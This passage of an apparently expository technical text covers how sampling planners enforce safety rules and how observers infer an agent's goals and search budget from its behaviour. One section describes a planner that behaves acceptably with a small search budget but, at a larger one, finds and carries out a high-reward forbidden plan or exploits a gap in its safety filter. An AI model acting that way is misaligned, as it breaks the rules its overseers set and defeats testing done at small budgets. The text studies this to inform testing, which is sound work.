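- A hard filter discards every candidate with a simulated violation, so the planner maximises $\hat V(c)$ among candidates with $\hat p(c)=0$.
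- A chance constraint allows a limited risk $\varepsilon$, so the planner maximises $\hat V(c)$ among candidates with $\hat p(c)\le\varepsilon$.

If a safety rule is enforced by a penalty, the agent will still break it when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 more than the safe route and fails 5% of the time. A penalty of 100 reduces its value by only 5, so even an exhaustive planner takes it unless the penalty is raised above 200. For a planner with 20 rollouts, no penalty is large enough to reliably prevent the shortcut, because 36% of the time none of the rollouts contains a failure and the penalty has no effect on the estimated value.

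A hard filter and a 1% chance constraint also allow this shortcut 36% of the time, because they rely on the same 20 rollouts. Twenty rollouts can't give a risk estimate of 1%, since one failure in 20 is already 5%.

The three methods differ more when the planner runs many rollouts. A hard filter becomes stricter with every extra rollout. If every available plan has a 0.1% risk, as may be true of any car journey, a given plan passes the filter 98% of the time with 20 rollouts, 37% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000. A chance constraint of 1% would correctly accept the plan. But a planner that enforces a chance constraint may use all of the permitted risk whenever this earns more reward. If each of 100 decisions carries an independent risk of 1%, the agent has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once, even though it meets its constraint every time.

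*Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mohamed, Ali and Liu, 2025) compares chance constraints with control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region. Barrier functions are based on the worst case, so they can make a robot too cautious or, in a crowd, leave it with no permitted action. Chance constraints reduce some of this caution but require more computation and a model of the probabilities.

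The filter's main weakness is that it may reject every candidate. Suppose each step of a random candidate stays within the rule with probability 0.9. About 35% of ten-step candidates then pass, but only 0.5% of 50-step candidates do. A planner that draws 100 of the 50-step candidates finds no permitted plan 60% of the time. As Younger (2026) points out in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, such a planner can't tell whether no safe plan exists or it has drawn too few samples. It then has to use a fallback, such as stopping, or take the least bad plan.

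Filters cause a further problem in model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a widely used method for robots. MPPI samples random variations of its current plan, gives each a weight that falls exponentially with its cost, and adopts the weighted average. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) describes a hard filter that gives any sampled plan that breaks a rule an infinite cost. This filter works only if at least one sampled plan complies. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) adds that rejecting plans leaves fewer to average, so a few can determine the result. The average can also break a rule that every remaining plan obeys. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into it.

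*BC-MPPI* (2025) multiplies each sample's weight by the estimated probability that it meets every constraint, instead of rejecting samples outright. Samples that are almost certain to break a constraint lose nearly all their weight, but one with a 10% risk loses only 10%, and a slightly lower cost can make up for that.

Tree search has its own versions of these methods. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes one that adjusts the penalty during the search according to the estimated violation rate at the root. If early rollouts miss a rare failure, the rule seems easy to keep, so the search lowers the penalty. *Threshold UCT* (2024) reports a related failure in tests on a map of Manhattan, where planners easily underestimated the quantity that a constraint was meant to limit. One planner's remaining allowance often grew so large that the planner effectively ignored the constraint. *ConstrainedZero* (2024)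 instead trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure. The network can detect danger even when none of the current simulations fails, but only if its training included similar situations.

### The scenario approach

Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 how many simulated futures are enough for a guarantee, even if the planner uses the same futures to optimise its plan and to check it. In their scenario approach, the planner draws $N$ independent scenarios and finds the best plan that obeys the rule in all of them. In predictive control, each scenario is one simulated series of disturbances up to the horizon (*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026).

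Let $d$ be the number of quantities the planner can choose, such as the force at each of ten steps. Let $x^*$ be the plan it finds and $V(x^*)$ the probability that this plan breaks the rule in a new scenario. If the problem is convex, which means among other things that any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, then

$$P\big(V(x^*)>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

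In the formula, $\varepsilon$ is the risk the designers will accept in the plan, and the right-hand side limits the chance that an unrepresentative set of scenarios leads to a plan with a higher risk. To choose ten forces with a 5% risk and 95% confidence, the planner needs 311 scenarios. To choose a single quantity, it needs 59, the same number as for one plan fixed in advance.

The number of choices, $d$, matters because it limits how closely the plan can fit the scenarios drawn. A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would allow a better plan. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that there are at most $d$ of these, however many scenarios the planner draws. If the planner draws one extra scenario after choosing the plan, the plan can break the rule in it only if that scenario would have been a support constraint in the enlarged set. At most $d$ of the $N+1$ scenarios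 are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to be the extra one, so the plan's average risk is at most $d/(N+1)$. With ten forces and 311 scenarios, this bound is 3.2%.

Stricter requirements need far more scenarios. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) compares how many are needed for 15 quantities, a risk of 0.1% and a one in 100,000 chance of an unrepresentative set. An earlier bound by Calafiore and Campi requires more than 200,000 scenarios, and Campi and Garatti's formula requires about 37,500. The paper's own method, designed for rare extreme events, needs about 2,000.

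Many planning problems fail the convexity condition. For example, a weighted average of two safe routes that pass an obstacle on opposite sides can run through the obstacle. A random-shooting planner can use a simpler guarantee, because it compares a fixed list of candidates. If it draws 1,000 candidates and tests them all against the same 194 scenarios, the guarantee gives 95% confidence that every candidate with no violations has a risk of at most 5%. The cross-entropy method can't use this guarantee directly, because it chooses later candidates based on the results of earlier ones. It needs fresh scenarios for the final check. Both guarantees assume that the simulated scenarios have the same probabilities as real events.

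### More samples and the same collisions

Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, measured how violations change with the number of samples. They simulated a four-legged robot walking through a cluttered space where it must not touch any obstacle. When the planned footsteps would lead to a collision, MPPI searched for safer ones, with penalties for simulated collisions. A separate trained controller moved the legs. The averages over ten random seeds were as follows:

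| Samples per round | Planning steps with a violation in the chosen plan | Time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| 256 | 15.7 | 30.9 |
| 512 | 8.4 | 34.1 |

Violations in the plans fell by three quarters, but actual contacts fell only as the number of samples rose from 32 to 256. They then rose slightly, by an amount within the variation between seeds. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining contacts to swinging legs and extra steps the controller took between the planned ones, which better footstep plans can't prevent.

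Planning time also matters, since the robot keeps walking while the planner works. Doubling the number of search rounds from three to six increased planning time from 220 to 570 milliseconds and contacts from 33.8 to 50.8. The paper attributes the extra contacts to plans that were out of date by the time the robot used them.

Younger tested a much larger increase, from 512 to 65,536 samples per round. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones, and each episode ended at the first violation. The planners used a model learned from recorded data and ranked every sequence that avoided the hazard zones above those that entered one. In the easier of two tasks, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 23% to 24% for MPPI and from 18% to 26% for the cross-entropy method. In the harder task, the share changed little. Younger used only one trained model per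 task and reports no significance test, so these changes may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the extra samples made the robot safer.

In 93% to 98% of these violations, the planner acted on a plan that its own model had already marked as breaking the rule. It had found no acceptable plan and had no fallback, so missed rare failures don't seem to explain most of the violations. Younger's alternative planner calculates the effect of small changes to a sampled plan and adjusts the plan accordingly, using the rule to guide the search as well as to check its results. This planner can report that it found no safe plan nearby, but across all the models tested it broke the rule about as often as the sampling planners.

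A safety margin around the hazards helped more. In the easier task, widening it from zero to half a metre reduced the alternative planner's violations from 57% of episodes to 7%, though the robot earned less reward at the widest margin. In the harder task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres, then rose to 43% at half a metre, where the planner often found no plan that kept the robot far enough from every hazard. The sampling planners showed the same pattern.

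The choice of method can matter more than the number of samples. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) reports a driving test with only 30 sampled trajectories per round, in which plain MPPI collided in every trial and a version with a learned barrier function collided in 6% of trials.

### Forbidden plans that only a large search finds

So far the planner's objective has included the rule. If the designers leave it out, sampling few candidates can prevent violations by accident. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, and one of the 1,024 possible sequences is very profitable but forbidden. That sequence is among the candidates 1% of the time if the planner samples 10, 62% if it samples 1,000 and 99% if it samples 5,000. An exhaustive planner always chooses it.

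Replanning makes the change even more abrupt. If the agent replans before every step like the corridor agent, it carries the forbidden plan through as follows:

| Candidates per step | Finds the sequence at the start | Carries it through to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about once in 140 million attempts |
| 100 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 52% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99% |

More simulation can reduce accidental violations and increase violations the planner chooses. A planner that tests a plan with ten rollouts overlooks a 5% risk of an accident 60% of the time, but with a hundred rollouts it does so less than 1% of the time. However, the better it searches, the more reliably it finds any high-scoring plan that its objective fails to forbid. The web page *AI Risk Demos* describes toy demonstrations in which a planner would usually behave acceptably with a small search budget and usually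 choose the harmful plan with a larger one.

Adding the rule as a hard filter solves the problem if the filter detects the violation. In a deterministic environment, one rollout of the forbidden sequence is then enough to reject it, whatever the search budget. If the filter has a gap, for example because a simulated sensor doesn't cover one corner of the zone, a larger search is more likely to find a sequence that uses the gap. Errors in a learned model can create similar gaps. In Younger's experiments, however, the planner that optimised its plans further did not overestimate their rewards noticeably more than the sampling planners did.

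An agent that breaks no safety rules at a small budget may therefore still break them at a large one. With 10 candidates, the agent would almost certainly never complete the forbidden sequence in a million attempts. With 1,000 candidates and the same objective and model, it would complete the sequence on about half of its attempts. Runs without a violation limit the estimated risk only for the budget used in those runs, so a test should use at least the largest budget the agent will have when deployed.

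## Inferring goals and planning effort from short runs

In the forbidden-sequence example, the tester knows the agent's objective and simulation budget. An outside observer may know neither and have to infer both from the agent's behaviour. This is hard with a sampling planner, because an agent that has a goal but finds no plan to reach it can act exactly like an agent without that goal.

### Inverse planning

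The usual method is inverse planning, which *AutoToM* (2025) traces to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009 on how people read goals and beliefs from behaviour. The observer lists possible goals and possible planners and works out how probable each pairing makes the observed actions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each pairing. If $g$ is a goal, $p$ a planner, and $a_t$ the action in state $s_t$, then

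$$P(g,p\mid a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(p)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,g,p)$$

This version assumes that the goal and the planner are independent before any run is observed, and that the planner, like the corridor agent's, keeps nothing from one decision to the next.

Suppose an observer sees the corridor agent collect at its first decision. Beforehand, the observer thought it equally likely that the agent wants the prize or has no interest in it, and equally likely that it draws ten candidates or 200. The calculation runs as follows:

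| Goal | Candidates | Chance of collecting | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the prize | 10 | 85% | 29% |
| Wants the prize | 200 | 4% | 1% |
| No interest in the prize | 10 | 100% | 35% |
| No interest in the prize | 200 | 100% | 35% |

The probability that the agent wants the prize falls from 50% to 31%. It would have fallen to 4% if the observer had known that the agent draws 200 candidates, but only to 46% if the observer had known that it draws ten. The same action can therefore be strong evidence about a goal or almost none, depending on how many candidates the agent draws.

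### The Boltzmann model and search difficulty

Most work of this kind uses the Boltzmann model as its planner:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the reward the agent would collect if it took action $a$ and acted optimally afterwards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls $\beta$ the rationality constant. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its choices approach optimal ones.

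Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann model's action probabilities depend only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to work out. In their example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. No set of rewards makes both choices optimal, and the Boltzmann model can't explain the change either, because the values of the two routes haven't changed.

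A small change to the corridor has the same effect. Suppose a moving walkway carries the agent through the last three steps, so it has to choose correctly only three times but still gets the prize after six steps. If the prize is worth 10 and a small reward is worth 1, the walkway doesn't change the value of advancing or collecting at the start, so the Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour in both corridors. But a planner with ten candidates sets out 15% of the time without the walkway and 74% of the time with it.

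The model also never makes a better action less likely than a worse one. An observer using the model who sees an agent set out 15% of the time must conclude that it prefers the small rewards. With $\beta=1$, the best fit is an agent that values the prize at 4.2 small rewards instead of 10, even though the real agent rarely sets out because it considers too few candidates.

### Latent inference budgets

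Jacob and colleagues replace $\beta$ with a budget $b$ that limits how long the agent searches. The observer doesn't know the budget, so the probability of an action is an average over all possible budgets, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_b P(b\mid\eta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,b)$$

A planner with reward function $R$ and budget $b$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s;R,b)$, and $\eta$ describes how budgets vary for one agent or one group of agents. The observer looks for the $R$ and $\eta$ that make all the observed actions most probable together. For example, if an agent that wants the corridor's prize is equally likely to have a budget of ten or 200 candidates, the probability that it sets out is 55%, the average of 15% and 96%.

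Jacob and colleagues compute the sum over all possible budgets without running the planner separately for each one. They use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return the best answer so far. A single search of 100 steps passes through every smaller budget, so it gives the choices for all budgets from 1 to 100, while separate searches would take 5,050 steps in total. A planner that draws random candidates one after another also works this way, but its choice depends on which candidates it draws, so the observer has to repeat the search many times or use a formula such as the one for the corridor.

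The first test used five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents estimated the value of a position from its distance to the exits, ignoring walls, and searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead for the best position they could reach. The latent budget model predicted 44% of their next actions correctly and recovered their search depths almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and the values of $\beta$ it assigned to the five agents did not differ significantly.

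The test was favourable because the observer's model had the same form as the planners that produced the data. The comparison is also hard to interpret, since guessing at random among four directions would be right 25% of the time, more often than the Boltzmann model. These agents also examine every path up to a certain depth, unlike sampling planners, so a small budget makes them short-sighted but not erratic. Their only randomness comes from the last step, where they apply the Boltzmann formula to their estimated values.

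In the chess test, Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about six million human moves, then used a tree search based on that network to predict further human moves. The network alone predicted 42.06% of them correctly, and a search with a fixed budget of 100 positions predicted 43.64%. Letting the budget vary with the player's rating raised the figure to 44.17%. An alternative method, which instead varied how closely the search followed the network's initial prediction, reached 43.77%.

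These gains in accuracy are small, but the budgets are more informative. The model assigned longer searches to stronger players, to players who faced stronger opponents and to games with more time per move. In chess the observer has to infer only the planning effort, because nearly everyone has the same goal of winning. Like AlphaZero's search, this one has no random rollouts, so neither test included the kind of luck that makes the corridor agent erratic.

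A third test applied the method to a game in which one player describes a colour and another picks it out of three. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about the other player behind each description. The inferred budgets showed such reasoning mainly among the more successful players and in the hardest rounds. The method did not consistently improve predictions, and when Jacob and colleagues grouped games by difficulty, the Boltzmann version did slightly better (83.5% against 82.7%).

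### Goals behind failed plans

A run that ends in failure can still be good evidence of a goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces sequential inverse plan search, a method for inferring goals from such runs. It assumes an agent that plans in pieces. The agent draws a random budget of states to examine, searches for a route to its goal within that budget, and follows the partial plan it has found. It searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also random, so the agent usually, but not always, explores the states that look closest to the goal.

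The observer runs this agent model forward for many hypotheses at once:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal.
2. Give each hypothesis a plan by running the agent's random search for its goal.
3. After each observed action, increase the weight of hypotheses whose plans led to it and reduce the weight of the others.
4. When a plan runs out, extend it with a new search.
5. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, copy them and drop the unlikely ones. Occasionally try a different goal or revise a plan from the point where it went wrong.

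Step 4 saves most of the computation. With the Boltzmann model, the observer first has to work out the best action in every relevant state for every possible goal. Sequential inverse plan search plans only as far ahead as the agent might have.

One set of experiments used a maze with locked doors, keys that each open one door, and three gems. In one run, the agent wanted the blue gem but picked up only one of the two keys it needed, and later had to turn back for the other. The method at first rated the yellow gem as the more likely goal, then switched to the blue one when the agent turned back. A Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because under that model an agent quite often undoes its own actions by accident. In another run, the agent used its only key on the first of the doors to the blue gem and could no longer reach the gem. The method still identified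 the blue gem as the goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge ten such runs, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the inferences of sequential inverse plan search and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer. This was a small pilot study, and its results are evidence about how people judge others, not about how accurate either method is.

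The table compares the methods' accuracy in four domains, measured as the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run. The last column is for a Boltzmann observer that received the complete run in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the states in that run.

| Domain | Possible goals | Sequential inverse plan search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with the run in advance |
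|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did badly mostly because it could not finish its calculations in the larger domains. In the maze it took an average of 154 seconds per step, while sequential inverse plan search took less than one. When the Boltzmann observer was given information about where to concentrate its calculations, it ranked the true goal first more often than sequential inverse plan search in every domain, although it assigned that goal a lower probability in three of the four. The clearest advantage of sequential inverse plan search in this test is therefore speed.

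Many of the inefficient runs came from the same agent model that the observer used. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five people play instead, the method still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the block task.

The corridor shows why failed attempts can be so informative. Suppose one agent wants the prize and has ten candidates, while another wants only small rewards but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The first agent is about twice as likely as the second to take one step into the corridor and turn back, and about 42 times as likely to take three steps and turn back. The ratio grows because a planner that wants the prize becomes more likely to continue as it gets closer, while an accidental advance is equally unlikely at every position.

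Sequential inverse plan search would need a small change before it could analyse the corridor agent, because the agent it models follows each partial plan to the end before planning again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest tree search and sample-based motion planners as possible additions. Another limit they name is that the observer needs a short list of possible goals.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, removed that limit for a word game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word. The blocks on the table could spell between 145 and 807 words. Their method guesses words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard guesses that the moves make implausible. For example, "pink" is a good guess after someone puts I on top of N and K, but not if they then put T on top of P, because they would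 have to remove the T to use the P.

The researchers compared this method with the guesses of 100 people. It matched them best when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. The overlap was then up to 0.36, slightly better than the 0.31 for an exact calculation over all the words. People who watch a planner may therefore be sampling too. An observer who considers only a few goals can also make a coverage error, by never thinking of the right one.

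Other recent work changes what the observer can infer. *AutoToM* automatically chooses which goals and beliefs to include in the model, which researchers used to do by hand, and adjusts the choice as it goes. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a robot should do from a few demonstrations. It expresses goals as short programs, which can include subgoals and the order of steps, and allows for imperfect planning of both the steps and the movements.

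### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from flaws

All these methods start from a hand-picked list of planners. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude without such a list. They treat any function that turns a reward function into a policy as a planner, and assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so more data would add nothing. Any reward function then fits, because some planner always turns it into the observed policy.

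An agent that always collects at the start of the corridor might be any of these:

- an agent that wants the small rewards and plans well
- an agent that wants the prize but never finds a plan for it
- an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule to collect
- an agent that hates the small rewards and always picks the action that is worst by its own standards

The last two explanations seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any explanation, a short extra program can run it to obtain the agent's policy, and another can turn that policy into the rule-follower's explanation, "no goal, and a planner that always outputs this policy". The rule-follower's explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the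 simplest explanation of any kind. The self-defeating explanation is about as simple as its sensible counterpart, because the two differ only by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than empty ones, because the sensible ones have to specify exactly how strong each bias is. The rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

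The mistake can be serious for a machine that tries to help. Whatever the machine does, some goal that fits the evidence would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply, namely beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they evidently share such assumptions.

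### Assumptions that make inference possible

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions weak enough to be plausible and strong enough to help. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The student may have wanted to finish early and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An observer who attributes all mistakes to random noise can't tell these two explanations apart.

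Their first assumption is that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. This rules out planners that follow a different arbitrary rule in each environment, but not the self-defeating agent, which plans the same way everywhere. They therefore also assume either that the agent is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what it wants in some of the tasks and can use those tasks to learn how it plans.

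They tried both by training a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated agents with various biases. Learning the planner could lead to better guesses about rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's planning errors outweighed this benefit, and an exact planner with a slightly wrong bias did better. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

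An observer who knows the form of the planner can sometimes infer its rewards by watching it under varied conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for agents that get a bonus for varying their actions, which makes them behave much like the Boltzmann model. If such an agent pursues the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant. However, the observer has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour may not include the true rewards. It develops algorithms that estimate the rewards and discount factors together for agents that share a goal but look different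 distances ahead.

A flawed planner can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and optimism, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, at some degree of irrationality, an observer with the correct model of the agent learned more about its rewards than from a rational agent. In one of their examples, a far-sighted driver on a motorway merges the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side.

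The corridor with the side door works the same way. A planner with ten candidates usually goes for the reward of 60 behind the side door, which reveals that it prefers the 60 to the small rewards. An exhaustive planner never reveals this, because it always finds the 100.

This advantage depends on modelling the flaw correctly. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated systematic errors as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. The model need not be exact, though, since an observer that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed noise.

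### The varied-corridor test

An agent that seldom sets out may not want the prize, or it may have too few candidates. The observer can find out which by shortening the corridor to three steps. A planner that wants the prize and has ten candidates then sets out 74% of the time instead of 15%, while an agent that doesn't want the prize still stays at the start.

If the agent does set out, however, the observer can't yet blame a lack of candidates. A shorter corridor makes the prize easier to find, but it also makes it cheaper, because the agent gives up three small rewards instead of six, and brings it closer in time. An exhaustive planner that values the prize at only four small rewards would collect in the long corridor and advance in the short one. So would an impatient exhaustive planner that values the prize at ten small rewards but gives each reward 30% less weight for every step of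 delay. The walkway solves both problems, because it reduces the number of choices without changing the price of the prize or the delay:

| Agent | Six steps | Three steps | Six steps with a walkway for the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the prize, ten candidates | 15% | 74% | 74% |
| No interest in the prize, any planner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slight interest, exhaustive planner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
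| Impatient, exhaustive planner | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The Boltzmann agent that values the prize at 4.2 small rewards also illustrates the problem. It sets out 77% of the time in the three-step corridor, almost as often as the planner with ten candidates, but its rate stays at 15% with the walkway.

An observer can also replace the prize with something the agent presumably wants, such as ten of the small rewards it regularly collects. An exhaustive planner would then always set out, even if it had no interest in the original prize. An agent that still sets out only 15% of the time has trouble finding the plan.

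These tests rely on the assumptions of Shah and colleagues, in particular that the agent uses the same number of candidates in each corridor. The contrast would be weaker if the agent searched longer when a problem looked hard. The behaviour also cannot rule out that the agent wants prizes only in corridors with walkways. The observer rejects that explanation because it is strange, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

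Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, turned the choice of test environment into a calculation. For each environment $\xi$, they compute the expected information gain, the average amount by which behaviour $D$ in that environment would reduce the observer's uncertainty about the planner's settings $\theta$:

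$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[H(\theta\mid D,\xi)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The simulated agents saw a tree with hidden rewards, lost one point for each reward they uncovered, and then chose a path. The observer knew how the agents valued rewards and had to work out from five runs whether they looked one, two or three steps ahead.

In a tree with two levels, the behaviour contained practically no information, and the observer was right a third of the time, no better than random guessing. Accuracy rose to 60% with three levels, 69% with five and 72% with six. The deepest tree gave the most information on average, but in one test two of the three planning horizons produced almost identical behaviour there, while all three could be told apart in the tree with five levels. When the observer also had to infer how much the agents could remember, five levels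 gave the most information overall. As with the walkway, the best environment therefore depends on which explanations the observer is trying to tell apart.

### Agents and devices

So far the observer has assumed that there is a goal to infer. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, test that assumption by comparing two kinds of explanation. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule. An agent chooses actions that serve a goal. The distinction follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people explain a falling stone by physics and a chess program by what it wants, depending on which works better. With equal initial odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

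$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{run})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents considered, and $M_d$ is the same for devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some probability of a mistake at each step. The results for six runs were as follows:

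| Run | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent, if goals may change | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
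| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient run is the most relevant to sampling planners. It took nearly twice as many steps as necessary. But the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple rule would have led there, and the many correct moves outweighed the mistakes. Random movement fitted both explanations badly.

The corridor agent could still fail this test. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes with the same probability everywhere, while a planner with ten candidates takes the wrong action 85% of the time at the start of the corridor and 0.1% of the time one step before the prize. In the long run, a device that advances with a different fixed probability at each position would fit this pattern better than their agents would. Adding ten-candidate planners to the observer's list of agents would change the result, because a single number determines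 all six of such a planner's probabilities.

Allowing goals to change can also mislead the observer. The method needed this option in the run with two balloons, because a device explained that run better than an agent with a single fixed goal did. In the corridor, however, the same option would lead the observer to interpret a false start as a change of goal, from the prize to the small rewards, although the agent wanted the prize throughout.

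A system can also have a high probability of being an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It plays well without search, by reacting to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of its play than a list of its millions of connection weights. Conversely, a planner whose few rollouts seldom reach its goal may be easier to describe as a device, even though it simulates the future before every action.

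## How many runs a judgement needs

One run of a sampling planner shows one sample of what it might have done. That can rule out some explanations of the agent, but most judgements about it concern probabilities, which an observer has to estimate from repeated runs.

### What one run can settle

An exhaustive planner that values the corridor's prize at ten small rewards always sets out for it, because the attempt takes only six steps. If an agent collects at the start even once, it is not an exhaustive planner with this goal and a correct model, however it behaves afterwards, because such a planner has zero probability of collecting there.

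The observation rules out only the combination of exhaustive search with the assumed goal and model. The agent may still search exhaustively but value the prize at four small rewards, or believe that the corridor is twice as long as it is. The observer also has to know which action is optimal, which may take more computation than the agent used. Real machines also make motor errors. If an exhaustive planner's motor does the wrong thing 1% of the time, one collection no longer rules out that planner, though it still favours a planner with ten candidates by about 85 to 1.

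A good action confirms much less. Seeing the agent set out favours an exhaustive planner over one with ten candidates by 7 to 1, but over one with 100 candidates by only 1.3 to 1. It doesn't favour a planner at all over a machine that advances whatever lies ahead.

### Five attempts in the corridor

To compare two explanations, an observer divides the probability of the observed behaviour under one by its probability under the other. The result is the likelihood ratio. If an agent sets out with probability $p_1$ under one explanation and $p_2$ under the other, and it sets out $k$ times in $m$ independent attempts, the ratio is

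$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{m-k}$$

Suppose the agent sets out once in five attempts, where an attempt is one decision at the start of the corridor. A planner with ten candidates sets out 14.6% of the time, so the probability of this result is 0.388. With 100 candidates, the planner sets out 79.3% of the time, and the probability falls to 0.0073. The result is therefore about 53 times as likely with ten candidates as with 100. Even an observer who had previously thought 100 candidates 20 times as likely as ten should now consider ten more likely, by 2.7 to 1.

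Five attempts can't separate ten candidates from 20:

| Times the agent sets out in five attempts | 10 candidates against 100 | 10 candidates against 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 to 1 for 10 | 2.2 to 1 for 10 |
| 1 | 53 to 1 for 10 | About even |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 for 10 | 2.1 to 1 for 20 |
| 3 | 9.5 to 1 for 100 | 4.7 to 1 for 20 |
| 4 | 213 to 1 for 100 | 10 to 1 for 20 |
| 5 | 4,800 to 1 for 100 | 22 to 1 for 20 |

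The strong results in the last column are rare, because even a planner with 20 candidates sets out four or five times in only 2% of cases. Suppose an observer sees five attempts and picks the budget that explains them better, with both budgets equally likely beforehand. The observer is right 96% of the time when the choice is between 10 and 100 candidates, but only 63% of the time when it is between 10 and 20. Telling 10 from 20 with 95% accuracy takes roughly 110 attempts.

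An observer with no particular budgets in mind can compute a confidence interval instead. If the agent sets out in one of five runs, the standard 95% interval for its chance of setting out is 0.5% to 72%. Any budget from one candidate to about 80 is compatible with that range.

These calculations assume that the observer sees every attempt. Suppose someone films 20 attempts and shows only one in which the agent turned down the prize. A planner with 100 candidates turns it down at least once in 20 attempts 99% of the time, and a planner with ten practically always does, so the clip provides almost no evidence about the budget.

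### Runs without a failure

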